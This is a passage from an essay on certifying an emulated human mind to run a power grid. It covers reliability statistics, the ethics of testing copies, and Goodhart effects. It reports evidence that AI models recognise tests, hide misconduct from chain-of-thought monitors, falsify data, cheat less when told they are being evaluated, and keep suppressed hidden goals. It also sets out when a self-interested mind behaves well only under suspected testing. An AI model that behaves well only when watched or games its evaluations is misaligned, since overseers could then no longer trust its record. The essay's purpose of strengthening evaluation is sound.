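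The engineer needs fewer trials than the flight system because she makes fewer decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to meet that target, while a program that receives one input a day needs about 1.3 years. The slow program makes far fewer decisions per flight, so each decision can be less reliable. If the engineer has 200 opportunities for misconduct a year, 300,000 trials are equivalent to 1,500 years in the job. Butler and Finelli warn that each test of a slow system usually takes longer, and that checking an answer may take longer than producing it. Both warnings apply to the engineer, since somebody has to decide whether each blackout was justified.

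*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. If a program has run for some time without failing, and we knew nothing about its reliability beforehand, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only 50%. More generally, after n clean trials, the chance of completing another m without failure is about n/(n + m). With 100,000 clean trials, the engineer would have a 99.8% chance of getting through a year of 200 opportunities without failing. That matches the certificate with a third as many trials as the 3/n rule needs, because this formula averages over all the failure rates she might have, while the 3/n rule requires 95% confidence that her rate is below a limit.

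Someone with good reason to trust her at the outset would need fewer trials. Littlewood and Strigini found, however, that nearly all the confidence has to come from that initial trust. Someone who concludes after a thousand hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million without failing must have more or less believed it already. A record of successful edits would build that belief only slowly. If a team's first eight edits all met the standard, and we knew nothing about its ability beforehand, the chance that its ninth will meet it is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%.

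Testers who correct a failure have to start testing again, because the correction changes the mind they are testing. If the engineer breaches in trial 250,000 and her editors adjust her, the earlier clean trials are evidence only about her mind before the adjustment. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about software, where a repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and the only way to gain confidence in the repair is to test for a long time again. Later repairs also help less, because testers tend to find the common faults first. In data Littlewood and Strigini cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

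Requiring two controllers to agree would reduce the testing needed only if they failed independently, and two copies of the engineer would tend to fail together. If independent controllers each committed a breach once in 1,000 opportunities, both would do so together only once in a million, and 3,000 clean trials of each would be enough to show it. Engineers call failing together a common mode failure, and *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) explains why software is particularly prone to it.

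Using two different people would help, but less than the multiplication suggests. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent failures would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult, so if one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. An order from a popular president in a real emergency might be a difficult input for almost anybody. Examiners would have to test two controllers together to learn how often both would fail, and they would again need three million trials to show a joint failure rate below one in a million.

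According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for the British nuclear industry dealt with the problem by never letting a safety analysis assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed greater reliability had to add separate safety systems. The engineer's certificate states a failure rate ten times lower than that limit, for a mind much more complicated than a reactor's shutdown program.

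### What more copies can't fix

Faster computers have made large numbers of tests more practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier argument and pointed out that it does not set a fixed numerical limit. When many simulations can be run easily, they wrote, the main doubts are whether the simulated environment is accurate and whether the procedure for marking answers right or wrong can be trusted.

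The engineer's certification depends heavily on whether the examiners have thought of the right situations. Suppose their list covers 99.9% of the opportunities to misbehave that she will meet. They can't rule out that she would misbehave in all of the other 0.1%, so her overall rate could be as high as one in 1,000, a hundred times the certificate's limit. Running another ten million trials from the same list would not lower that maximum.

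A second team of designers can give some idea of how much the first has missed. Suppose one team finds 60 kinds of situation in which she misbehaves and another finds 40, with 24 in common. The second team has found 40% of the first team's list (24 of 60). If it has also found 40% of all the kinds that exist, there are 100, and the two teams have missed 24. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. But if both teams went to the same universities and read the same accident reports, they will tend to find the same weaknesses, and the estimate will be too low. Examiners should therefore choose teams with very different backgrounds, perhaps including someone convicted of fraud.

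All the copies also share the engineer's state of mind when the operators saved her. If she had just come back from holiday, all million copies will be rested and cheerful when they are offered the staged bribes. In real life, some of her temptations will come during a divorce or after three bad nights. Examiners need saved states from many different weeks, including some from after the edit, because an edited mind may have new kinds of bad weeks.

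Hour-long trials can't reveal changes that take months. The engineer might turn down every bribe this year but slowly come to despise the ministers who keep overruling her. A trial lasting one year of her life would cost $175 million to $700 million at the memo's prices. It would take 1,500 clean trials of that length to show that the chance of such a change in any one year is below 0.2%, at a cost of $260 billion to $1 trillion. At five times human speed, each would still last about ten weeks. (Certifiers can also watch for drift after she takes the job.)

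Power is the hardest thing to stage. Examiners can give her convincing control panels and a few actors for an hour. But over a year, a person who controlled a country's electricity would receive visits from bankers and journalists, make allies, and change what other people did. She might order a survey of public opinion or ask a foreign laboratory to check a calculation, and somebody would have to invent plausible answers. Each invented answer could introduce an error into the simulation or make her suspect a test. No one knows what the right answers would be, because no country has been run this way.

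The most realistic trials would also be those in which her actions changed the simulated world most, and such changes can be hard to score. A scorer can easily see that she took a bribe, but two honest scorers might well disagree about whether a reorganisation of the grid that left her indispensable was good engineering or a slow seizure of power.

### Whether it is wrong to test copies like this

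If emulations are conscious, each of these trials would involve deceiving a person, often frightening her, and then switching her off. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates this moral problem with an imaginary emulation called Emma, built from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her makers repeatedly let her believe she has escaped into the real world, and give her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. If she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her and try again. They also put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values survive. By the time they release her, her copies have lived through about ten billion years of testing.

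Three million one-hour trials would total only about 340 years, but they would raise some of the same objections. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which Emma's makers may wrong her, including deceiving her, making her suffer and destroying her copies. Deception is hard to avoid, because a mind that knows it is in a laboratory has reasons to behave well that it would lack elsewhere. The deception also has to be thorough. After a staged threat against her children, the engineer would really fear for them, and when she telephoned her husband, an actor or a program would have to answer.

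Deleting a copy after an hour may do little harm. The saved state survives, so perhaps the engineer loses only an hour, like a patient who remembers nothing of an operation. This seems much less plausible after a year, when the copy will have made friends and plans that the saved state has no record of. The argument also depends on whether the copy and the saved state are the same person, which philosophers dispute. Operators could store the copies instead of deleting them, but Bradley and Saad argue that keeping backups reduces wrongful destruction only by increasing wrongful creation, and that someone would still have to ensure that nobody ever destroyed the backups.

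The problem remains even if we doubt that emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's. At 1%, if deleting a copy with such interests is as bad as killing a person, deleting three million copies is as bad in expectation as killing 30,000 people. They do not claim that this calculation should settle the question, but they point out that we would never let an airline or a drinks company impose a risk that large.

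Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's makers can't justify her suffering by saying that her life is good on the whole, or that they will make up for it with pleasure later. In an example they take from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, if you punch a colleague in the nose, you can't defend it by saying you once helped her get a large pay rise. Copies are even harder to compensate, because a copy who spent her only hour in terror gains nothing from the pleasant retirement of the engineer who gets the job.

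A certifier has a better excuse than a company that wants to sell Emma's labour, because the tests protect millions of people who depend on the grid. But this excuse holds only if the emulation is going to get the job. The government can avoid both tormenting the copies and putting an untested mind in charge of the electricity by appointing somebody else. Bradley and Saad similarly think that Emma's makers can hardly claim self-defence against a danger they knowingly created.

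Examiners could at least reduce the harm. When the aim is to test her competence, they can announce storms and equipment faults as drills, as is done with airline pilots. A bribe requires deception but need not cause much distress. Threats and bereavement are the cruellest tests, so examiners should run them last, and only on a version that has passed all the others. This would spare many copies, although the certificate would still require 300,000 trials involving threats.

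The engineer's consent might seem to justify the rest. Bradley and Saad doubt that consent could work for Emma, partly because her makers would have to shape her mind before she could consent. That objection is weaker for the engineer, who was an adult human before she was scanned and could have agreed then to let examiners deceive and frighten her copies. People can consent to deception without knowing the details, as a soldier does when agreeing to a mock kidnapping on an unannounced date. Every copy would remember agreeing, though that memory might make her suspect a test.

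Their other objections still apply. They argue that consent to severe treatment mainly for other people's benefit needs stronger evidence than consent to a routine medical procedure, and that someone whose mind keeps changing may not go on consenting. A soldier can usually call off the exercise, but a copy who believes that criminals are holding her children doesn't know there is a test to call off. The engineer also agreed before the edit changed her, and if the edited version is happy to undergo the tests, the edit may be the reason.

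Examiners could check her consent as they go. After a trial they could tell the copy the truth, give her time to recover, and ask whether she would let them do the same to other copies. Because the copies start out alike, her answer would be good evidence of what the rest would say. If the unedited version says she would never have agreed had she known what the trial was like, the examiners should stop, even if the edited version tells them to carry on.

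## What happens when a mind is tuned to pass its tests

Restoring the engineer's saved state after a test erases what she learned from it, but her editors still know how she did. If she takes a staged bribe, the editors can adjust her and test again until some version refuses. That version remembers none of the earlier tests, but the editors used the results to produce it. Its clean record is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than the same record from an untuned mind.

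### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily until then. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something (printed in *Problems of Monetary Management*, 1984). In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line. Most people know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

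In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell concluded from evaluating social programmes that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will corrupt whatever it was supposed to monitor (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). In one of his examples, an experiment in Texarkana, a school system paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the test, and argued that they had agreed only to raise scores on it.

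A company that earned a fee for every certified emulation would be tempted in the same way. Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt its emulations' scores. Under Campbell's law, the emulations themselves may also get worse, because raising scores takes time away from work on honesty, and some ways of raising scores are dishonest.

### Picking the best of 10,000 edits

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four kinds, according to what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. The simplest kind, which they call regressional, occurs because every score reflects partly what we want and partly noise, so the candidate with the highest score is likely to have a lot of both. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone.

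Suppose the editors make 10,000 copies of the engineer, each with a small random edit, and keep the copy that scores highest on a moral identity scale. Nobody knows how strongly scores would correlate with conduct among these copies, so we'll assume the correlation of 0.22 found among humans, and that both follow bell curves. The highest of 10,000 scores averages about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected conduct is only 3.85 × 0.22, or 0.85, standard deviations better than the average copy's, and there is about a 19% chance that it is worse than average.

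| Edits tried | Winner's expected score | Expected true gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.34 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.55 | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.71 | 2.53 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.85 | 3.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.07 | 3.79 |

Trying more edits still helps a little, but the gap between the score and the real gain keeps widening. A better test would help far more. If the editors replaced the scale with a measure that correlated at 0.45 with conduct, as an average of 30 behavioural tests might, the highest-scoring of 10,000 edits would have an expected gain of 1.73. With the original scale, they would need to try about 300 trillion edits to expect the same gain.

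*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest kind to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it accordingly. An honest company would report a gain of 0.85 standard deviations rather than 3.85. But this discount assumes that the correlation of 0.22 still holds 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, only about one person in 17,000 scores that high, so the psychologists who measured the correlation had almost nobody like that in their samples.

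### When a few errors are very large

Even the gain of 0.85 may disappear if the errors don't follow a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a score as the sum of true quality, V, and an independent error, X. It then examines how the expected V of candidates who score at least t changes as t rises.

If the error has light tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, the expected quality keeps rising with t, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. If the error has heavy tails, and those of V are sufficiently lighter, then

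E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

as t grows. In words, the candidates with the very highest scores are on average no better than candidates picked at random.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post on the same work, explains why. On a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the values that are at least four standard deviations above average are also at least five above. Values become rare so quickly further out that a very high total most likely combines a fairly large error with fairly high quality. If the error has a heavy tail, a huge error isn't much rarer than a large one, so nearly all the very high totals come from a huge error and ordinary quality.

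For example, suppose the test has no maximum score, and one edit in 1,000 gives the engineer a manner so reassuring that the scorers overlook whatever she does. This adds between 10 and 100 standard deviations to her score but is unrelated to her conduct. If the editors try 100 edits, there is a 90% chance that none has this effect, and the expected true gain from the highest-scoring edit is about 0.50. If they try 1,000, the expected gain falls to about 0.26. If they try 10,000, about ten will produce the reassuring manner, one of them will almost certainly score highest, and the expected gain is practically zero.

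Capping the test score would help. With a cap at three standard deviations, about 13 ordinary edits would tie with the ten reassuring ones, and an editor who picked at random among all the tied edits could expect a gain of about 0.4. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap can do harm when extreme outcomes matter. A trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses. Likewise, a certifier who capped the penalty for any one breach would stop distinguishing bad breaches from disastrous ones.

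Some readers of the post objected to the word "catastrophic", because a result no better than random selection only returns you to where you started. That may be true when the average candidate is harmless, but it is less true of edits. Shulman expected most experimental alterations to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, so a random edit might well do the same. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also describes a worse case, in which the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Among the top scores, a higher score then tends to go with lower quality.

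The assumption of independence is a more serious weakness, and Kwa and colleagues accept that it seems to fail in practice. They give an example in which the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, but are large for middling candidates and nonexistent for very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go to middling candidates whom the test has overrated. A character test could easily have errors like that. Scorers might all rate an exceptionally honest engineer accurately, but disagree widely about one of ordinary honesty who is good at explaining herself.

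Nobody knows how the errors of character tests are distributed at such extremes. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two programs that grade language models' answers looked mostly light-tailed, but we can't infer from this that honesty scores are too. A certifier would do better to read the winning edit's test runs than to assume a bell curve, since a score far above all the others may mean the test has gone wrong.

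### Extreme scores and wrong causes

Extremal Goodhart, in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary weather may read too low in a hurricane that exceeds its design limits. Suppose examiners count how many of her own mistakes the engineer reports. Among human engineers, those who report more are probably more honest. The editors then push her count far beyond the human range, to 4,000 reports a day, some of them about trivial mistakes. The regulators stop reading them and miss one about a failing transformer. Her high count isn't due to luck, so retesting her would give the same result.

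Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody changes a score without changing what made it a good sign. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with the length of answers. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, choosing longer answers need not improve their quality. Guilt might work the same way in the engineer. People who expect to feel bad after doing wrong behave slightly better, perhaps because concern for the victims causes both the guilt and the good conduct. If so, an edit that gave her the guilt without the concern could leave her still taking bribes and feeling guilty afterwards. But if fear of guilt stops people from doing wrong, the same edit would work. The correlation is the same under both explanations, so editors would have to change her guilt and watch what she does to learn which is right.

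Experiments with oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and social bonding, suggest how an edit might look good on one test and bad on another. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2010 that men who inhaled it cooperated more with members of their own group in a game played for money. In further experiments the following year, Dutch men who had inhaled it favoured their own group more. They did so, for instance, when deciding whether to sacrifice one person, who had either a Dutch name or an Arab or German one, to save several others. Examiners who tested only cooperation within a group would have reported an improvement.

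This evidence is not strong. Critics pointed out that the men mostly favoured insiders and showed little hostility to outsiders. The older and more famous claim that inhaled oxytocin makes people more trusting is also poorly supported. Nave, Camerer and McCullough (2015) reviewed the attempts to replicate it and found no reliable effect, and a preregistered replication by Declerck and colleagues (2020), with 677 participants, found no overall effect. A certifier shouldn't conclude from these studies that oxytocin biases people towards their own group.

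Fabiano raises this worry about cooperation-enhancing drugs in general, so it doesn't depend on oxytocin. If the editors made the engineer more cooperative and tested her only with her colleagues, they might miss that she had started covering up those colleagues' mistakes. He also expects a drug that greatly increased cooperation to make people more willing to undergo further changes. The engineer might then resist each round of editing less, even when she had good reason to resist.

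### Subjects who work on the score

In adversarial Goodhart, someone exploits the proxy to serve goals that differ from the certifier's. The Texarkana contractors did this, and a company that sells edits or the engineer herself could do it too. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the supposed case of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began breeding cobras for the reward. If examiners gave the engineer credit for every bribe she reported, she could ask a friend to offer her more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* leaves this variant out of its experiments because the models it studied were not capable enough to plan such things, though an emulation of a clever adult would be.

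Humans raise their scores this way without any editing. Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983), who thought that Defining Issues scores mostly reflect political ideology, had students take the test once as themselves and once as they imagined someone with different politics would. Conservative and moderate students scored higher when they answered as a radical, though their own moral reasoning had presumably not improved. Markoulis (1989), in *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, gave a similar task to 75 politically active young adults in another country and interpreted the results as support for Emler. McGeorge (1975) had earlier found that students told simply to make a good impression did not raise their scores. They may not have known which answers the examiners wanted, but an emulation who had read the literature on the test would know.

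Personality questionnaires are easier to fake, because the desirable answers are obvious. In a meta-analysis by Viswesvaran and Ones (1999), people told to make a good impression raised their scores on the main personality traits by about half a standard deviation or more. Birkeland and colleagues (2006) found that real job applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness than people who weren't applying for anything. Some of this difference may be real, since conscientious people may be more likely to apply. Applicants also seem to exaggerate less than they could.

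The damage depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose a fifth of applicants raise their scores by one standard deviation by exaggerating, and are otherwise like the rest. Exaggerators will make up about 32% of those hired if the employer takes the top half, and about 64% if it takes the top 5%. I calculated these figures by assuming that scores follow bell curves. A government choosing one mind out of thousands is far more selective than either employer.

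Defenders of these questionnaires reply that real applicants' answers still help predict job performance. Employers who hire hundreds of people can reasonably be satisfied with that, but it is less reassuring for someone choosing a single controller from the very highest scorers, where exaggerators are most concentrated.

Tuning could also produce a false score without any intention to deceive. An edit that made the engineer believe she was incorruptible would raise her score on any questionnaire, and she would be answering sincerely, so examiners who looked for signs of lying would find none. Editors who select thousands of times on what minds say about themselves will tend to end up with a mind that has a flattering opinion of itself.

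### If she suspects a test

So far the engineer has been trying to look good in general. A subject who can recognise a test has a simpler strategy, which is to behave well during tests and as she likes the rest of the time.

A clean record is evidence of good character only to the extent that a bad mind would be less likely than a good one to produce it. A good engineer would refuse the staged bribe because she doesn't take bribes, and a bad one who knew the contractor was an actor would refuse it too. If both were certain to refuse, an engineer's refusal would leave the examiners as unsure about her character as before.

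She might recognise only some of the tests. If a bad engineer recognised nine tests in ten, regardless of what kind they were, 300,000 clean trials would count as only 30,000. They would show that her breach rate was below about one in 10,000, which is ten times the certificate's limit. Examiners could fix this by running ten times as many trials. But she is unlikely to recognise every kind of test equally often. She might be fooled by every small bribe but see through every staged chance to seize the grid, because the grid scenes are the hardest to build. In that case, running more grid scenes would not help.

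She could suspect tests even though no copy remembers one. The certificate's rules are public, she may remember consenting to be tested, and a programme of two million trials would be hard to keep out of the news. Tuning makes matters worse. If some edits happen to make her warier of strangers with money, those versions will pass more often, and the editors will keep them. After enough rounds they may have bred a mind that is good at spotting examiners, without anyone having intended it. (AI developers already measure how often their systems recognise tests.)

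Examiners might try to use her suspicion. If she can never be sure that a situation is real, she has a reason to behave well in all of them. Airports already do something similar when they insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep baggage screeners alert. But she may be behaving well only out of prudence, and how well that lasts depends on what is at stake.

Suppose a purely self-interested engineer would gain G by misbehaving if the situation is real and lose L if it is a test, and she thinks the chance of a test is p. She will behave well if pL is greater than (1 − p)G, which means p is above G/(G + L). If a bribe is worth as much to her as the job she would lose, she will refuse it whenever she thinks a test is more likely than not. If control of the country is worth a thousand times as much to her as the job, she will behave well only if she is more than 99.9% sure that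 she is being tested.

She would probably become more confident that the grid was real, because a year of storms, newspapers and quarrelling ministers would give her much better evidence than she had on her first day. Fear of a test would then still stop her from taking small bribes, but it would no longer stop her from seizing power. For a job with modest powers and frequent audits, a certifier may need to find only prudence in a candidate, and most employers rely on it.

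Suspicion can also make a good engineer look bad. If she thinks the call from a dialysis clinic is part of an exercise, she may use it to find out how the backup system behaves, and the examiners will record that she ignored dying patients. To interpret that failure, they would need to know what she had believed, and asking her would help only if she told the truth.

Examiners can watch how hard a controller tries to find out whether she is being tested. Trying hard is weak evidence of dishonesty, because an honest controller also wants to know whether an alarm is real. The evidence would be stronger if she checked mainly before doing something that would benefit her, and rarely before a difficult decision that would not.

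### Keeping the tests honest

The usual protection against tuning is a held-out test, one the editors didn't use to make or choose the edit. It works well against luck. If the chosen edit scored high because of a few lucky answers, it will probably score lower on the held-out test.

But a held-out test of the same kind has the same flaws. If moral identity questionnaires have a reliability of 0.8, the best of 10,000 edits, which scored 3.85 on the first, would be expected to score 3.85 × 0.8, or 3.08, on a new one. The editors could easily take this as confirmation, yet the expected gain in conduct is still 0.85. New questions remove the luck in particular answers, but a flattering self-image raises the score on both questionnaires. The held-out test should therefore be of a different kind. For example, if editors tune the engineer with questionnaires and written dilemmas, the certifier could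 judge her by staged situations from designers the editors have never met, though a mind that recognises staged situations in general would still pass them all.

A test stops being held out once editors start responding to its results. A mind that breaches once in 100,000 opportunities, exactly the certificate's limit, has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a breach. If the editors submit twenty slightly worse minds one after another, each has a little less than a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is close to 64%. Doubling the requirement to about 600,000 clean trials per mind reduces that chance to below 5%.

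This correction works only if the editors learn nothing except that each mind failed. If examiners also tell them that the engineer gave way to a man posing as her old professor, the editors can make her suspicious of old professors and submit her again. The safest rule is to report only a pass or a fail, limit the number of attempts in advance, and write new situations whenever details get out. Editors will object, with some justice, that they can't repair a fault nobody describes to them. Examiners could describe a failure to them and then permanently move that situation, and everything resembling it, from the held-out tests to the tuning tests.

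Separate teams for editing and testing make leaks less likely. An outside evaluator exposed the teaching of test answers in Texarkana, which the contractors had little reason to expose themselves. The testers' pay should not depend on how many minds pass. Leaks can still happen, because both teams will have read the same research and people change jobs. Separating the teams also doesn't prevent selection between companies. If fifty companies each submitted one mind at the certificate's limit, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one passed 300,000 trials, and the public would hear mainly about that one. Publicly registering every attempt before testing starts would let a certifier count the failures.

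Editors could also search less by using a theory to choose their edits. They might suppose, for instance, that the engineer hides mistakes because she dreads humiliation, and weaken that dread. If the theory is right, she should admit embarrassing mistakes more often, admit trivial ones about as often as before, and treat bribes much as she always did. A lucky edit is unlikely to produce this whole pattern, and one that merely made her eager to please would probably raise her scores everywhere. Because the editors would try only a few edits, luck would inflate the results less, and they would have less reason to push any trait beyond the human range.

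But few such causes are understood well enough. Fabiano argues that moral traits have unusually complicated origins, and that we are badly placed to study them because we see human morality from the inside.

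## What tests of AI systems show about minds trained to behave well

AI companies already do to language models roughly what the engineer's editors want to do to her. They train a model on a huge amount of text, train it further to be honest and keep within its instructions, test its behaviour, and publish the results in a document called a system card. So far, language models are the only systems whose dispositions people have edited and then vouched for based on such tests.

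### System cards as certificates

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accompanied a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Like the engineer's certificate, the card describes a standard of conduct (respect restrictions, stay within the task, tell users the truth) and a range of situations, but it sets no maximum breach rate and has no expiry date. Its main claim about character, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeats, is that Astra is "better aligned" than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

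The best evidence for this is a matched comparison, much like the one examiners could run on two versions of the engineer. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' past work and had Sol and Astra each take the last step, leaving the earlier conversation unchanged. An automated monitor flagged anything a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times. McNemar's test gives a χ² of at least (73 − 34)² / 107, or about 14, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance if the tasks were independent.

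But the monitor judged the models by their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. Part of the drop in flags may therefore come from Astra revealing less misconduct rather than committing less. The absolute rate, about one flag in 1,600 tasks, is also more than 60 times the engineer's limit for deliberate breaches, although some of the flagged actions were probably honest mistakes.

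Developers sometimes base their assessment of a new model on their assessment of an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cites the company's judgment that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, posed very low alignment risk, and reports that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. This saves work, but if the company was wrong about Fable 5, it may be wrong about Opus 5 for the same reason.

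### Models that suspect a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of training models against "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* explains that the models of the time were not capable of full-blown schemes, so the researchers counted covert actions such as lying, withholding information and deliberately breaking rules. They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against such actions, then tested them in more than 180 environments, many very different from the training.

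After training, covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the training also made the models' reasoning more explicit about the possibility that they were being tested. Removing such remarks from the reasoning increased covert actions, and adding them reduced covert actions.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a model acts covertly 10% of the time when it suspects nothing and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If training only raises the share of tests it suspects from 20% to 80%, covert actions in testing fall by two thirds, from 8.2% to 2.8%, even though the model's conduct outside tests hasn't changed. In this example, suspicion alone could hardly explain a drop as large as o3's, because the rate can't go below 1% even if the model suspects every test. The real training probably did some good, but the study doesn't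 show how much of it would carry over to real use.

The same researchers gave a model a hidden goal and then tried to train it away. The training only suppressed the goal, and the right prompts brought it back. In another experiment, they took a model that had already had the safety training and trained it further purely for performance, and its covert actions increased again. This supports the clause in the engineer's certificate that forbids further edits, even those unrelated to honesty.

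Training for ability can also make a model suspect that it is being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experimental training run in which the model often claimed to remember tasks it had seen before. He thinks this model's test awareness came mostly from training for ability, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's came mostly from alignment training. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months. Editors who only wanted to make the engineer cleverer might also make her better at noticing when she is being tested.

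Recent measurements of evaluation awareness are high, though developers don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI and Apollo count how often a model mentions testing in its written reasoning. Anthropic looks inside the model for signs that it is treating the situation as a test and that this affects a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures.

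| Model | Where | Share of runs showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks (OpenAI) | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort | Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's audits (cheema) | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's audits | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's audits | 43% |

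cheema complains that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives almost no indication of whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a fair complaint, because a mind that recognised every test and behaved the same way regardless would be perfectly safe to certify.

Counting how often a model says it is being tested can also miss many cases where it recognises a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's silence about testing is no evidence that it is unaware. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that the company's models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

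Apollo's work on Astra shows how an examiner can acknowledge the limits of its tests. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days with Astra and saw that it often suspected it was being tested, so Apollo said that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

### Changing what a model believes

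*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) examined how suspicion of being tested affects a model's behaviour. peralice gave models a task with an opportunity to cheat and, in some runs, added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, so peralice rightly calls the result tentative. If it holds up, developers can't assume that signs of a test will affect a new version as little as they affected the old one.

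*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to add a marker to its output when it took a situation for a test. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the marker almost to zero. Telling it that it was now in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because someone can still test a system that is in use. The engineer might likewise suspect on her first day at work that she is still being tested.

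Suspecting a test can also make conduct look worse than it is, as it would if the engineer thought a clinic's call was an exercise. Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how six models behaved in a test and in similar real coding work. In the test, each model met a barrier it was supposed to respect, such as a refusal of access. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected the barriers less often in the test than in real work, by between 10 and 37 percentage points.

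The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of this. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings respected the warning 61.3% of the time. Those that guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions respected the warning only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook it for the malicious instruction.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, although the researchers could match tests to real cases only roughly. A test like this could therefore help the engineer's editors choose between two edits, even if it can't measure her breach rate.

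A mind can be good at spotting tests without plotting anything. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic seemed to get better at detecting signs of a test. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples.) This makes sense, because someone who wants to please an examiner has to work out what the examiner wants. So editors who made the engineer more agreeable might also make her harder to test.

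### More realistic tests

Developers are trying to build tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared traditional alignment tests with replays of real conversations, in which the new model takes over partway through. GPT-5.2 showed signs of thinking it was being tested roughly 100 to 1,000 times more often in the traditional tests than in real use. In the replays, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

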